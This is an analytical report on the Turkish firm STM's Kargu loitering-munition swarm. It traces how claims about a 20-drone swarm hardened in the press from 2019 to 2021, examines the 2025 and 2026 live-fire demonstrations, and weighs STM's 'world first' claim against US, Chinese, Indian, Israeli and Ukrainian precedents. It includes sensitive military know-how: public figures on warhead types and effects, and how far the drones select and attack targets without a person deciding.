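# STM's 20-drone Kargu swarm and the claim of a world first

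## What STM and the press said about a 20-drone swarm, 2019 to 2021

The Kargu is a small Turkish attack drone with four rotors that carries an explosive charge and destroys itself on its target. Its maker, the Ankara defence firm STM, introduced it in 2017. From 2019, STM and then the Turkish press said that about 20 Kargus could operate together as a swarm. In 2026, STM called an attack by 20 Kargus a world first.

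The statements of 2019 to 2021 show only that STM claimed the swarm capability in some early form and said it had held first trials in 2019. Neither STM nor the newspapers gave a date or place for a flight by 20 drones, released a flight record or named an outside observer. STM still described its swarm work as research in July 2021, and its published test with 20 Kargus and live ammunition dates from January 2026.

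### The drone and its maker

STM is an affiliate of the Presidency of Defence Industries, the state body that runs Turkey's arms procurement, according to an STM press release (2021). It also works on warships, satellites and cybersecurity. The Kargu is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that can wait over an area before it dives on a target and explodes. Newspapers usually call it a kamikaze or suicide drone, although a Kargu that finds no target can fly back and be reused.

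*Turkey Now Has Swarming Suicide Drones It Could Export*, a June 2020 article on the American defence news site The War Zone, describes the improved version, the Kargu-2, more fully than most. The drone weighs about 15 pounds (7 kilograms), flies at up to 90 miles per hour and stays in the air for up to 30 minutes. Its radio link reaches about six miles (10 kilometres) with a clear line of sight. The warhead weighs around three pounds and comes in three kinds: a fragmentation charge for people in the open, a thermobaric charge (which kills by blast and heat) for buildings and caves, and a shaped charge for light armour. STM's figures from 2021 are similar, with a warhead of up to 1.3 kilograms.

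A Kargu operator can fly the drone manually, pick a target on the video feed and order the attack, or enter fixed coordinates and let the drone fly there like a missile. In what The War Zone calls the semi-autonomous mode, the operator sends the Kargu to an area where it detects and engages targets on its own. The operator can redirect it or call off the attack while the radio link holds. STM gave a more restrictive account in 2021, saying that human operators completely control every mission and that the drone's autonomy covers only navigation. The difference matters for a swarm because one person cannot steer 20 drones by video at once, so other operators or software must do part of the work.

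### What makes a group of drones a swarm

Twenty drones launched together are a swarm only if they coordinate with each other to carry out one task, rather than each flying its own mission, as in a mass launch. Journalists often confuse the two. When 13 crudely built drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018, some Western outlets reported the first swarm attack in history. Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* rejected the label because swarming drones communicate in flight and react to changing conditions by themselves. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* also uses the term loosely, describing a "swarm" of 18 drones that hit Saudi oil sites in September 2019 and then saying, in the same paragraph, that the drones did not communicate with one another.

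STM used the word "swarm" just as loosely. *Drone Ordusu Cepheye Gidiyor* ("The drone army is going to the front"), an undated article from the firm's research arm, STM ThinkTech, calls the 13 drones in Syria a swarm too. So when STM calls a group of drones a swarm, that alone doesn't tell a reader much about how they work.

STM had more exact terms available in Kaderli (2019), *Sürü İHA Sistemleri* ("Swarm UAV Systems"), a research report it published in February of that year. The report defines a swarm as a number of unmanned aircraft cooperating on a given task, and distinguishes two ways of controlling them. Under centralised control, the drones have little autonomy and do not communicate with each other. The operator collects information from each one, coordinates them and sets each one's task in advance. Such a system is simpler and easier to optimise, but it handles a broken drone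 or a lost radio link poorly. Under distributed control, every drone shares information and makes decisions while the operator supervises. This requires far more autonomy, and Kaderli notes that its complexity had kept it out of use until recent years, but when one drone fails, the others can carry on with the task.

The number of drones does not show which of the two kinds of control is in use. STM ThinkTech mentions the 1,218 drones that Intel flew for the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and points out that in such shows an operator runs pre-programmed drones from a central computer. Twenty Kargus in a neat formation could look much the same from the ground under either kind of control. Kaderli lists both as architectures for swarms, so STM's statement that 20 Kargus "can operate as a swarm" does not show which one they use.

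### Plans and first trials, 2018 to 2019

STM's plans for a drone swarm predate the figure of 20 drones. In an undated article from about 2018, STM ThinkTech set the goal of turning the firm's small drones into prototype swarms within that year. The author placed Turkey just behind the United States and China, which had shown experimental swarms in 2016 and 2017.

In February 2019, Kaderli wrote that STM "plans" to use the Kargu in groups, together with the fixed-wing Alpagu and the surveillance drone Togan, as the first "national" example of swarm intelligence, meaning the first made in Turkey. Kaderli is very unlikely to have meant a world first, because the same report describes an American test in which 103 small drones, released from an F-18 fighter, formed up in the air.

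A figure of about 20 drones was circulating by May 2019, when STM exhibited at the Turkish arms fair IDEF. STM ThinkTech reported that at the fair the firm "shared" the first examples of multi-drone operations carried out with Kargus numbering in the twenties. Of everything published in these years, this statement comes closest to claiming that 20 Kargus really flew together, but it is weak evidence. STM may have shared a film, a set of slides or a briefing. ThinkTech gave no date or place for the operation and named no witnesses, and "multi-drone operation" is a vaguer term than "swarm".

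Two months later, on 17 July 2019, STM posted a YouTube video titled "Kargu - The Kamikaze Drones Getting Ready For The Swarm Operation". It shows several Kargus flying in formation, which centrally controlled light-show drones can also do. It is unconfirmed whether the video shows 20 drones. The title refers to preparation for a swarm operation rather than a finished capability.

In September, Daily Sabah's *Domestically-developed kamikaze drones to join Turkish army’s inventory as of 2020* (2019), drawing on the newspaper Hürriyet, claimed that 30 upgraded Kargus were about to enter service and would be able to destroy an entire brigade and a warship. The claim is not in quotation marks, so it is unclear whether it came from STM's head, Murat İkinci, or from a journalist. It is not credible, because The War Zone cites tests in which one fragmentation warhead was effective against people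 only within a circle about 20 feet across. Thirty such circles cover less than 900 square metres, roughly an eighth of a football pitch, whereas a brigade is usually several thousand soldiers spread over kilometres of ground. The Daily Sabah article also seems hastily written, since it gives each drone's weight as "less than 70 kilograms", evidently a slip for seven.

İkinci told the paper that if one drone came under attack or malfunctioned, the other Kargus "will be able to replace it" and perform the preset mission. Kaderli attributes this kind of resilience to distributed control, and the remark is the first sign that STM had more than a mass launch in mind. But İkinci was describing what drones due the following year would be able to do.

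The swarm seems to have made little impression abroad at this stage. On 26 September 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wrote to Turkey's foreign minister about the Kargu. It cited Hürriyet on artificial intelligence and facial recognition, and an STM promotional video on the drone's ability to "fire and forget" once it has target coordinates. It asked how a human would stay in control of targeting and attack, but did not ask about swarming.

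### The report of June 2020

The version that spread internationally came from Anadolu, Turkey's state-run news agency, in June 2020. Its journalists had visited STM's plant in Ankara, where the firm was filling orders for more than 500 Kargus. They did not tour a test range, and their report contains no eyewitness account of a swarm.

STM reprinted the English text on its website. STM's *AA Tours State of the Art Turkish UAV Maker* (2020) says the Kargu can work alone or "as part of a swarm of up to 20 platforms since exercises began" the year before. The Turkish text, which survives in Haber Aero's *Otonom drone Kargu'da hedef ihracat*, has "20'den fazla" (more than 20) instead of "up to 20", and "ilk uygulamalar" (first applications or first trials) instead of "exercises". English readers will take "exercises" to mean military manoeuvres, but the usual Turkish word for those is "tatbikat",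 which Anadolu did not use.

OSTİM (2020), the industrial zone that houses the plant, also wrote "more than 20" in its version of 15 June. This matches the Turkish wording, so OSTİM did not inflate the figure, though it can look that way beside Anadolu's English text, which has "up to 20". OSTİM credited an STM press release for part of its story, which suggests that the larger number came from the firm. Why the English text differs is unknown. "Up to 20" sets a maximum and "more than 20" a minimum, and a firm with a logged flight of, say, 22 drones would not have needed either phrase.

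Every version qualifies the claim immediately after making it. Work was continuing on the swarm algorithms and on getting the drones to perform different tasks. KERKES, a Turkish programme to let drones navigate without satellite positioning, also had to finish before the swarm could function smoothly "in any environment". A drone that depends on satellites can lose its way when an enemy jams the signal. The damage can be worse for a swarm, because drones that exchange positions to keep their distance and divide up an area need to know where they are. A swarm without KERKES might therefore perform well on a test range without jamming but fail in battle.

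Anadolu also reported in English that STM would be able to offer Kargus "with full swarming abilities" in approximately 12 to 18 months, after the completion of KERKES. Counted from June 2020, that would be the second half of 2021. In the Turkish version, the 12 to 18 months begin when KERKES ends. STM reported in July 2021 that KERKES was still going on, with promising tests, so on that reading full swarming could not be expected before the middle of 2022. By 2025 STM was describing the Kargu as integrated with technologies for both swarming and flight without GPS.

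### How the wording hardened

Much of this caution disappeared within days. The War Zone's headline said that Turkey "now has" swarming suicide drones, but the article reported that "work is underway" to let up to 20 Kargus attack as a swarm, and that it was unclear how closely STM expected to network them. The article added that even a rudimentary massed attack by 20 drones would be a significant gain. That is true, but such an attack would be a mass launch rather than a swarm.

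Other sites then emphasized the stronger claims. DroneXL's *Turkey has swarming suicide drones ready for export* (2020) changed The War Zone's "could export" to "ready for export" in its headline, although the text below still described the work as under way. Army Recognition, citing the same article, wrote that the Kargu "can also unite in a swarm of 20 drones", without mentioning in that sentence that the work was unfinished. DroneDJ's *Turkey is to soon receive over 500 Kamikaze Kargu drones* described the 20-drone swarm as "sure to take out the target".

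The most misleading change came from merging two statements. Anadolu had written separately that the Kargu had benefited from use in the field and that it could work in a swarm of up to 20. Daily Alert's *Turkish Military Acquiring 500 Kamikaze Drones* (2020), a news digest, said the drone had benefited from field use "both as a single platform and as part of a swarm". Anyone who read only the digest would believe that Turkish troops had already used a 20-drone swarm in combat. Forbes, as summarised by Turkish Minute, by contrast called swarming a "forthcoming addition".

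In July 2021 STM announced its first export contract for the Kargu. Girgin (2021), in *Turkey does first exports of 'kamikaze drone' Kargu*, an Anadolu story carried by the newspaper Yeni Şafak, repeated that as many as 20 Kargus could work together, "as proved in exercises began to be conducted 2019". This strengthens the English sentence of June 2020 by replacing "since" with "as proved in", which explains the broken grammar. Girgin reported no new trial, and the exercises are the same unspecified ones of 2019.

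STM's release about the same contract contains neither the word nor the number. The firm wrote only that its research and development programmes for swarm operations were "successfully continuing". It also stated that the Kargu's autonomy stops at navigation, which limits what a swarm could have meant at that point. Drones with that much autonomy might keep formation and avoid collisions, but they would not choose targets and divide them up among themselves, which is where distributed control would matter most in an attack.

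All the articles trace back to STM, mostly through Anadolu, and none of the later writers added an observation of their own. Ten outlets repeating the figure of 20 are therefore no better evidence for it than STM's own statements, and in those years STM said that trials had begun but the work was not finished.

### Who said "world first"

No known statement by STM or a newspaper dated 2019 to 2021 calls the Kargu swarm "dünyada ilk", the first in the world. A Turkish headline with those words may exist, but the phrase can't be reliably traced to any outlet. The recorded claims are of Turkish firsts. Kaderli wrote of the first *national* swarm, and the web address of the Hürriyet article that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots cited contains "ilk drone gücü 2020'de", roughly "first drone force in 2020". A careless translation could have dropped "national" from such a phrase and turned it into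 a claim of a world first, though there is no proof that this happened.

The explicit claim of a world first came much later. In January 2026, after the live-ammunition test, STM still spoke of "A First for Türkiye, Among a Select Few Worldwide". According to STM, its general manager, Özgür Güleryüz, claimed a first in the defence history of the world only in May 2026, after a second demonstration with 20 Kargus. *STM’nin sürü İHA'ları Ateş Serbest-2026'ya damga vurdu* (Kartal, 2026), an Anadolu story, repeated the phrase in October.

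## What the tests of 2025 and 2026 showed

Between July 2025 and May 2026, STM publicised three demonstrations of a Kargu swarm, the last two with 20 drones and live warheads. The demonstrations make it likely that one operator can send about 20 armed Kargus to a place and have them attack almost simultaneously. They are much weaker evidence for STM's claim that the drones find targets, share them and divide them up among themselves, because spectators cannot see what the software is doing and STM has published no flight data from any of the three events.

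STM (2025) presented the first demonstration as a film at the IDEF arms fair in Istanbul. *Swarm UAVs Score Direct Hits in Live Ammunition Test* (STM, 2026) covers the second, and STM (2026) reported the third a day after it happened. The table is based on these three releases.

| | Film, July 2025 | Polatlı, January 2026 | EFES-2026, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Released 24 July; filming date undisclosed | Announced 27 January; exact day undisclosed | Night of 20 May |
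| Place | Undisclosed | General Nahit Şenoğul firing range, Ankara province | Doğanbey exercise area, near İzmir |
| Kargus | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| Warheads | 3 anti-personnel, 3 armour-piercing | Anti-personnel, live | Anti-personnel, live |
| Targets | A mock vehicle and a group of personnel | Three, type undisclosed | Number and type undisclosed |
| Operator | Role undisclosed | One, who gave a single attack command | One; no mention of an attack command |
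| Observers | None named | Turkey's defence procurement chief, two lieutenant generals, other officers | Defence minister, chief of the general staff, foreign delegations |
| Published result | Film of the attack | "Direct hits" on the targets | Targets "neutralized" |

### The film of July 2025

STM says the film shows six Kargus taking off together, flying in formation and detecting the two targets. The three drones with anti-personnel warheads then dive towards the personnel, while the three with armour-piercing warheads head for the vehicle. The warheads probably did not explode, since STM later called Polatlı its first swarm test with live detonations.

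This is the only one of the three events in which the drones had to match warheads to targets. Both 2026 runs used only anti-personnel warheads, so STM has not shown this matching with live ammunition. *Swarm Technologies*, an undated page on STM's website, lists swarms with mixed warheads as something the firm is still working on.

A film like this can show that six drones flew and where they dived. But an editor can join several attempts into one, and a viewer cannot tell whether the drones recognised the vehicle or had its coordinates from the start. In an Anadolu interview at the same fair, STM's general manager, Özgür Güleryüz, referred modestly to the firm's "swarm studies" (Yeni Şafak, *Turkish defense firm STM's tactical drones to become game-changer on battlefield*, 2025).

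### Polatlı, step by step

According to STM, the January run began with 20 Kargus taking off under one operator. Officials on the range could have counted the drones and the people controlling them. Film can confirm the number of drones only if all 20 appear in one unbroken shot, and it can't rule out a second control station off camera.

The swarm then flew to the target area "autonomously". Observers could see the drones arrive in formation, but that alone does not show autonomy, because light-show drones can also fly in formation by following stored routes.

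Over the area, the Kargus split into three sub-swarms, each with a separate target. This step should require distributed control. Observers could see the groups form, but not why each drone joined its group. According to STM's technology page, its swarms can split by "deterministic methods", meaning fixed rules, or by AI-driven algorithms. A fixed rule, such as assigning drones 1 to 7 to the first target, would require no decision in flight. STM has not disclosed which method it used at Polatlı. *Single-drone era ends as STM tests live swarm strike*, an analysis on the defence news site TurDef, makes the same point about the balance between dynamic and pre-programmed tasking.

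The order to attack came next. STM's Turkish release, *Türkiye'de Bir İlk* (2026) ("A First in Türkiye"), describes it as "operatörün tek bir komutu", a single command from the operator, so this detail was not introduced in translation. Someone standing beside the operator could have confirmed it.

The attack is the easiest step to verify, because anyone present could judge whether the explosions came close together and whether the three targets were hit. But "direct hits" does not specify how many drones reached their targets and exploded. Twenty drones for three targets is an average of six or seven each, so every target could be destroyed even if several drones missed or failed to explode.

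### What rests on STM's word

STM says its swarm uses distributed control. Each drone carries object-detection software, shares what it finds with the others and takes on tasks according to priority and warhead. The drones avoid collisions, can join or leave the swarm in flight, and can carry on if some are lost. Against jamming, STM lists KERKES and a CRPA, an antenna design that suppresses hostile signals.

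These claims describe a product rather than test results. STM attached a list of 13 features to the July 2025 film and a nearly identical list to both releases in 2026. STM did not specify in these lists which features the drones used in the tests.

STM's claim about surviving losses probably describes what the swarm could do, not something that happened in the test. In English, STM credited the Polatlı swarm with "maintaining mission continuity even when certain elements became inoperative during the operation", which suggests that some drones dropped out and the rest finished the job. In Turkish, STM said only that the system showed the flexibility to continue if some elements dropped out. The Turkish wording is more likely to be right, because STM mentions no lost drones anywhere else in its account.

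STM did not report using a jammer at the Polatlı range or testing with satellite navigation switched off. Joint Forces News' *HAVELSAN Demonstrates POYRAZ Quadcopter Swarm* (2026) reprints a release from the same week in which Havelsan, a Turkish rival, said it had simulated communication problems during its own swarm demonstration. That claim also comes from the company itself, but it at least describes a test condition. STM had tied full swarming to KERKES in 2020, so a test under jamming would have been the natural way to show that it had delivered what it promised.

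STM's releases on the two live-ammunition runs also leave out:

- how many of the 20 drones hit, missed or failed to explode;
- whether the firm had tried the run before, and how often it had worked;
- whether there was any air defence on the range, although STM says the purpose of a mass attack is to overwhelm air defences;
- whether the operator or the drones knew the target positions before take-off.

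The last omission matters most for interpreting the tests. If the targets' positions were known beforehand, the 20 Kargus could have flown to stored coordinates and dived when signalled, without finding targets or sharing information. STM calls the targets "designated", which is consistent with this possibility but doesn't prove it.

STM could easily settle much of this by moving a target after take-off, ordering two drones to drop out halfway, or switching on a jammer while outsiders watch how the swarm reacts. Army Recognition's *STM Executes Türkiye’s First Live-Fire Drone Swarm Using 20 KARGU Loitering Munitions* (2026) is enthusiastic about the test but likewise treats repeatability and performance under heavier electronic warfare as things STM still has to show. The article also mentions "confirmed direct hits" but names no one outside STM who confirmed them. There seems to be no independent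 eyewitness account of the Polatlı run.

### The night of 20 May 2026

EFES-2026 was a much more public event. It brought 10,388 personnel to western Turkey, including 1,305 guests from 50 countries. The defence ministers of Azerbaijan, Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina watched the night firing, according to C4Defence (2026), a Turkish defence magazine. Journalists also attended. It was still a planned display, and STM (2026) had announced the Kargu swarm's part in it beforehand.

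Lionel (2026) gives the fullest account of the night in *Fire, Steel and Code*, a report for the website Military Africa. In the scenario, a large Akıncı drone first detected an enemy mobile communications centre. A wave of other Turkish attack drones then struck it from several directions. The Kargus attacked surviving elements and mobile systems in the same area in a second wave.

The Kargus did not have to search unknown ground in this sequence, because another aircraft had already located the enemy position. They may still have had to pick out individual targets within it. Other drones had also just attacked the same place, so damage on the ground would be weak evidence of how well the Kargus performed. Neither point is apparent from STM's release.

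Army Recognition's *EFES 2026 Reveals Türkiye’s Future Warfare Vision* (2026) also describes the Akıncı detecting the target. Army Recognition attended the event, but its description of the scenario is so close to Lionel's that both probably drew on the same official briefing, and its lines on the Kargu follow STM's release. Lionel attributes the number of drones to Güleryüz, who told the media that 20 Kargus had operated on a single trigger activation. The figure of 20 therefore also comes from STM, and would have been hard for a spectator to check at night.

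Ardiansyah (2026), in *Türkiye Showcases Strategic Self-Sufficiency at EFES 2026*, reported from the press decks that the Kargus shared out targets, flew through electronic interference and struck with live ammunition. A journalist could see the strike but not the interference, and STM did not claim that anyone had jammed the drones that night, though it had good reason to mention jamming. Ardiansyah calls the exercise "a carefully staged declaration of industrial sovereignty".

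Other coverage adds little on the swarm itself:

- Breaking Defense's *The sights of Turkey’s Efes military drill* (2026), a photo report from the site, has pictures of the night firing but no mention of the Kargu swarm.
- Defence24's *The most diverse military drills?* (2026) embeds two posts by the Turkish defence ministry from that night. In one the ministry wrote that fire from land, sea and air had hit the targets, and in the other it credited F-16 jets. Neither names the Kargu. Defence24's own line about one operator and 20 drones closely matches a sentence in Daily Sabah (2026).
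- Fiorenza (2026), in *Exercise ‘EFES-2026'*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, confirms the place and dates from a Turkish officer's briefing on 19 May, the day before the swarm flew.

In another Janes article, *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions*, Yaylali is careful to introduce the claims that the Kargu supports swarming and resists jamming with "According to STM".

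This silence doesn't count against the demonstration, since a ministry or a photographer had dozens of other weapons to cover. Witness accounts support the claim that Kargus made a massed attack with live warheads in front of foreign guests, but none of those guests appears to have published an assessment of it. The swarm may not be in regular service yet. C4Defence lists "kamikaze swarm drones" among the systems Turkey plans to introduce later, although the army has had the Kargu itself since 2018.

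No newer test of a Kargu swarm is publicly known. In the most recent Turkish swarm flight on record, another firm, Baykar, tested ten of its K2 attack drones in formation, according to the OECD's *Baykar Tests Autonomous Swarm Kamikaze Drones* (2026), an August entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards.

### How autonomous was the attack?

STM's statements about the operator do not obviously agree. In January, STM said the Kargus attacked "upon a single operator command". In May, Güleryüz praised the "fully autonomous destruction of targets", and STM's Turkish release, *Dünya Savunma Tarihinde Bir İlk!* (2026) ("A First in World Defence History!"), used the equally strong phrase "tam otonom şekilde" (in a fully autonomous way). Yet STM's technology page describes software that identifies potential targets and presents them to the user, which suggests that a person decides what happens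 next.

All three can be true of the same system. The drones fly out by themselves, scan the area and report what they find. The operator reviews the findings and gives one order to attack, and software then guides each drone onto its target. Someone at STM could call this "fully autonomous" because nobody steers the drones, while a lawyer or a soldier would point to the human order to attack.

STM's own usage supports this reading. In a release that Joint Forces News (2026) carried on 18 May, STM wrote that the Kargus at Polatlı had "autonomously engaged" their targets under the control of a single operator. STM had said in January that the operator ordered the attack in that same run. Güleryüz's remark about a single trigger suggests that a person gave an order at EFES as well. In the May release, STM also called Polatlı a world first, having earlier called it a Turkish first.

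But the trigger may have only launched the drones, and the software may then have chosen what to hit with no further human input. Nothing STM has published rules this out. If that happened, the swarm would come close to what diplomats call a lethal autonomous weapon system, a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated.

TurDef describes the Polatlı set-up as "man-on-the-loop", meaning a human defines and supervises the mission but does not have to approve each strike. The label is reasonable, but it doesn't specify how much the operator knew. STM has not said whether the person at Polatlı saw all three targets before giving the command, could have removed one, or could have stopped the drones once they began to dive. STM advertises that its software means the operator doesn't have to watch every drone's video feed. A single command might therefore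 be a considered decision about three identified targets, or little more than consent to whatever the software had found.

The operator would have even less control if the radio link failed. TurDef expects a swarm of this type to keep following its last instructions if it loses contact, though STM has not disclosed what the Kargu does. The operator could not then call off the attack.

STM's position has changed considerably since 2021, when it said that the Kargu's autonomy covered only navigation. In both of its 2026 releases on the live-ammunition runs, the firm advertises drones that can "autonomously distinguish between personnel and vehicle targets and engage accordingly".

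## Whether any of it was a world first

STM's 20-drone Kargu swarm may have been a world first, but only as the first swarm to attack with live ammunition during a military exercise. That was STM's main claim in May 2026. No earlier case is publicly known, but nobody outside STM seems to have checked the claim. The swarm was not the first military drone swarm, or the first with 20 or more drones, because the United States flew 103 together in 2016. It was also not the first to attack with live warheads, since Ukrainian troops were doing that in combat by 2025.

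The table compares each possible claim with the strongest known rival. STM has made only some of these claims itself.

| Possible claim for the Kargu | Strongest known rival | Did the rival's drones coordinate? | Live warheads? | Who reported it | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First military drone swarm | US, spring 2015: 9 small drones | Yes | None mentioned | US Navy | False |
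| First with 20 or more drones | US, October 2016: 103 micro-drones | Yes | None mentioned | US defence officials | False |
| First swarm of loitering munitions | China, September 2020: up to 11 in formation | Unclear | Unclear | The developer, on video | Undecided |
| First in service | Israel, May 2021: small groups of quadcopters in combat | Yes, by most accounts | No, other weapons made the strikes | An Israeli officer | Unsupported |
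| First with live warheads | Ukraine, by 2025: small groups of attack drones | Yes | Yes | Ukrainian troops | False |
| First with 20 or more live warheads | US, January 2026: 3 attack drones in Florida | Yes, according to the software's maker | Yes | The software's maker | Plausible |
| First with live warheads in an exercise | US, November 2025: 20 quadcopters in Hawaii | Yes, according to the software's maker | Probably not | The software's maker; a US Army photographer confirms a swarm display | Plausible |

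### Earlier swarms

The US Navy flew a drone swarm two years before STM introduced the Kargu. The Office of Naval Research's *LOCUST* (2015), an April press release, reports that the Navy had fired Coyote drones from launch tubes and, in a separate demonstration, flown nine drones that autonomously synchronised and kept formation. The programme relied on drones sharing information with each other and was meant to overwhelm an opponent, the same purpose STM now advertises. Its manager, Lee Mastroianni, also claimed a first, saying that this level of autonomous swarming had never been done before.

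STM already knew about the best precedent for the swarm's size, the American test with 103 small drones. In 2019 Kaderli wrote that those drones had been told what to do but not how to do it. According to the US Department of Defense, three F/A-18s released the drones, called Perdix, in October 2016. The drones all communicated with one another, had no leader, and could adapt when one joined or left the group. STM lists much the same abilities for the Kargu swarm. The department mentioned no warheads, so the test doesn't show who first attacked with a swarm, but it rules out any Turkish first based on size or distributed control alone.

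China then flew larger groups. The state-owned electronics group CETC launched 119 fixed-wing drones in June 2017, according to China Daily's *China launches record-breaking drone swarm* (2017). Tate's *China likely to deploy new multiple UAV launcher in near future*, written for Janes, reports that CETC flew 200 that November. These flights are weaker evidence of coordination than the Perdix test, because China Daily describes only catapult launches and formations.

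CETC was also selective about the record it had broken. Mönch's *Swarm Intelligence Key to Future Development* gives the sequence as 50 drones for the US Navy, 67 for CETC in November 2016 and then 119. It omits the 103 Perdix drones, which had flown a month before CETC's 67. The earlier Chinese swarm was unarmed, according to Popular Science's *China is making 1,000-UAV drone swarms now*, and its makers used computer animation to show drones diving into a missile launcher.

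India's demonstration was closer to what STM had in mind. On 15 January 2021 the Indian Army flew 75 drones at its annual parade in Delhi. The defence ministry described the attacks as "simulated offensive missions" in a statement reprinted in *Newspapers Clippings* (2021), a digest from DRDO, India's military research agency. The Hindi daily Navbharat Times, in an article in the same digest, reported that the drones communicated with each other and that a "mother" drone released four smaller ones, each with its own target.

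Press reports soon made the Indian attacks sound more real. Shephard Media's *Indian infantry to get swarms of UAVs* describes small quadcopters making "kinetic attacks on simulated targets". Military & Aerospace Electronics' *India demonstrates swarm of small unmanned aircraft able to locate targets* (2021) refers to "explosive kamikaze attacks", repeating a Forbes story. The ministry's version is more likely to be right, because the army was performing at a parade in the capital and the ministry would have had little reason to play down real explosions.

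India may also have had its swarm in service before Turkey. An India Today article in the DRDO digest cites officials who said the army bought the first five drones in August 2020 and more in the following months. The article isn't very reliable, since it places the 2018 drone attack on Russian bases in Russia rather than Syria. The purchases also don't prove that troops could use the drones as a swarm.

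Israel has a stronger claim to the first use of a drone swarm in combat. In May 2021 its forces flew small groups of quadcopters over Gaza. Defense One's *Israel’s Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021) calls this a world first, as does an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy. Both articles use the phrase "true drone swarm", so they may not be independent, and the institute concedes that little is known about the event.

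TurDef's *Israel Uses AI-Controlled Drone Swarms in Combat* quotes an Israeli officer who counted more than 30 sorties. Each quadcopter watched its own patch of ground for rocket launches, and other aircraft or ground units then attacked the launch site. An operator could have assigned the patches in advance, so this alone doesn't prove that the drones coordinated much, but TurDef also reports that they could communicate. The swarm mainly found targets for other weapons, unlike the Kargu, which is itself a weapon.

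None of this supports a claim that Turkey was the first to put a swarm into service, because there is no public evidence that its army uses the swarm version of the Kargu.

### The first swarm of loitering munitions

A Chinese test in September 2020 used drones much more like the Kargu. The War Zone's *China Conducts Test Of Massive Suicide Drone Swarm Launched From A Box* describes a video of the test, in which a CETC institute launched loitering munitions from helicopters and a 48-tube truck launcher. Up to 11 flew in formation while a person directed them on a tablet, and their cameras then zeroed in on mock targets.

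It is unclear whether any warheads exploded. The War Zone describes "kinetic strikes", while Tate calls the attack simulated. The video also does not show that the drones were exchanging information. In the South China Morning Post's *China tests swarm of ‘suicide drones’ launched from a truck and helicopters*, a military insider said the drones were still at an early stage, jamming was a key concern and the artificial intelligence was too slow to react.

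STM may have preceded the Chinese test, since its video of Kargus in formation dates from July 2019, 14 months earlier. But that video is no better proof of coordination than the Chinese one. The US Navy is also a candidate if the Coyotes it fired in 2015, which could carry various payloads, count as loitering munitions. STM isn't known to have claimed this first, although it has a better case for it than for some of the firsts it did claim.

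### How STM's claim grew in 2026

On 27 January 2026 STM called the Polatlı run a first for Türkiye and said it demonstrated swarm capabilities "held by only a limited number of nations worldwide". Army Recognition took this to mean that other countries had already carried out swarm attacks with live ammunition. If that reading is correct, STM was acknowledging that it had not been first.

The admission is less clear in STM's own sentence, which refers to "advanced swarm operation capabilities" in general, because a country could have those without ever having detonated a warhead. Still, if STM had believed in January that it had achieved a world first, it would have had strong reason to say so, but it announced only a national first.

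By 18 May, STM was calling the same Polatlı run "a world-first in live-fire swarm operations" in a company text carried by Joint Forces News. STM isn't known to have published any new facts about the test between the two descriptions, or to have explained the change. Quwa, a defence news site, and Daily Sabah repeated the stronger claim but attributed it to STM.

Three days later, STM claimed the world first for EFES-2026. Güleryüz now called the January runs "successful field tests" and said the firm had gone a step further at the exercise and "achieved a world first in defence history". Both claims can be true only if Polatlı was the first live-fire swarm operation anywhere and EFES was the first during an exercise. The second claim would then depend entirely on the words "during a military exercise", because STM says 20 Kargus had already made the same kind of attack four months earlier.

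STM also limited the May claim to "sub-cloud UAVs", a term it did not define. The term is probably a literal translation of a Turkish expression for small drones that fly below the clouds. If so, it excludes larger aircraft but barely affects the comparison, because the main rivals were also small drones. One day after the attack, STM also said that it "has been recorded in global military literature", but cited no publication.

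### Live warheads outside Turkey

STM's 18 May statement did not limit the claim to exercises, so it is false if combat counts as a live-fire operation. By 2025, Ukrainian troops were using small groups of armed drones that, once a person had set the target, decided among themselves which would attack first and when. One officer's unit had used the coordination software more than 100 times. These groups were much smaller than STM's swarm of 20, but the phrase "live-fire swarm operations" does not specify a minimum size.

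Auterion, an American drone software company, also claimed a first in January 2026. Auterion (2026) announced that on 13 January one operator at Camp Blanding, a military range in Florida, had sent three drones against three targets at the same time. Each drone carried a live warhead designed to pierce heavy armour. The operator assigned the targets and authorised the strike, while the software handled navigation, kept the drones out of each other's way and guided them onto the targets. Members of four US services watched, but the published details come from the company, as with Polatlı.

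Auterion's headline announced a "Global First in Combat Drone Swarms", but in the text the company claimed only that this was the first time "a company" had demonstrated such a strike with small, expendable drones under live fire. The claim excludes armies, including Ukraine's, for which Auterion says it has shipped more than 30,000 of its drone kits. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* also limits the claim to "a commercial provider". Army Recognition's *Auterion Conducts First U.S. Kinetic Drone Swarm Strike Controlled by Single Operator* presents the event as an American first.

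STM's qualifier, "during a military exercise", similarly excludes both Auterion's range test and everything Ukraine has done in combat. Either company's claim can mislead even if it is true, because readers are likely to remember "global first" or "world first" and forget the conditions.

It is unclear whether STM's test at Polatlı came before Auterion's strike in Florida. STM announced its test two weeks after the strike but has not disclosed the date of the flight. STM's swarm was much larger, however, with 20 armed drones to Auterion's three. STM's best claim to a world first would probably be the first swarm attack with 20 or more live warheads, for which there is no publicly known rival. That claim would also be more informative about the technology than the exercise claim, because coordinating 20 armed drones is harder than coordinating three.

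### The case for the exercise claim

STM's exercise claim is narrow but has some substance. At EFES, Kargus with live warheads attacked as part of a larger scenario in front of foreign guests, and no earlier swarm is publicly known to have done that. An exercise is also more demanding than a company test because the drones have to fly at a set time alongside other forces, and the firm can't quietly repeat a failed attempt.

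Recent Chinese demonstrations do not refute the claim. CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), state television footage from 25 March, shows an engineer saying that a swarm called Atlas has identified a command vehicle by itself, after which one drone closes in on it. According to Army Recognition, the swarm had to pick the vehicle out from several similar-looking targets. This demonstration shows more about target recognition than anything STM has published about its live runs, but it took place on a test range. Asia Society's *PLA Watch* (2026) describes a Chinese naval unit training in January against waves of suicide drones, but those strikes were simulated.

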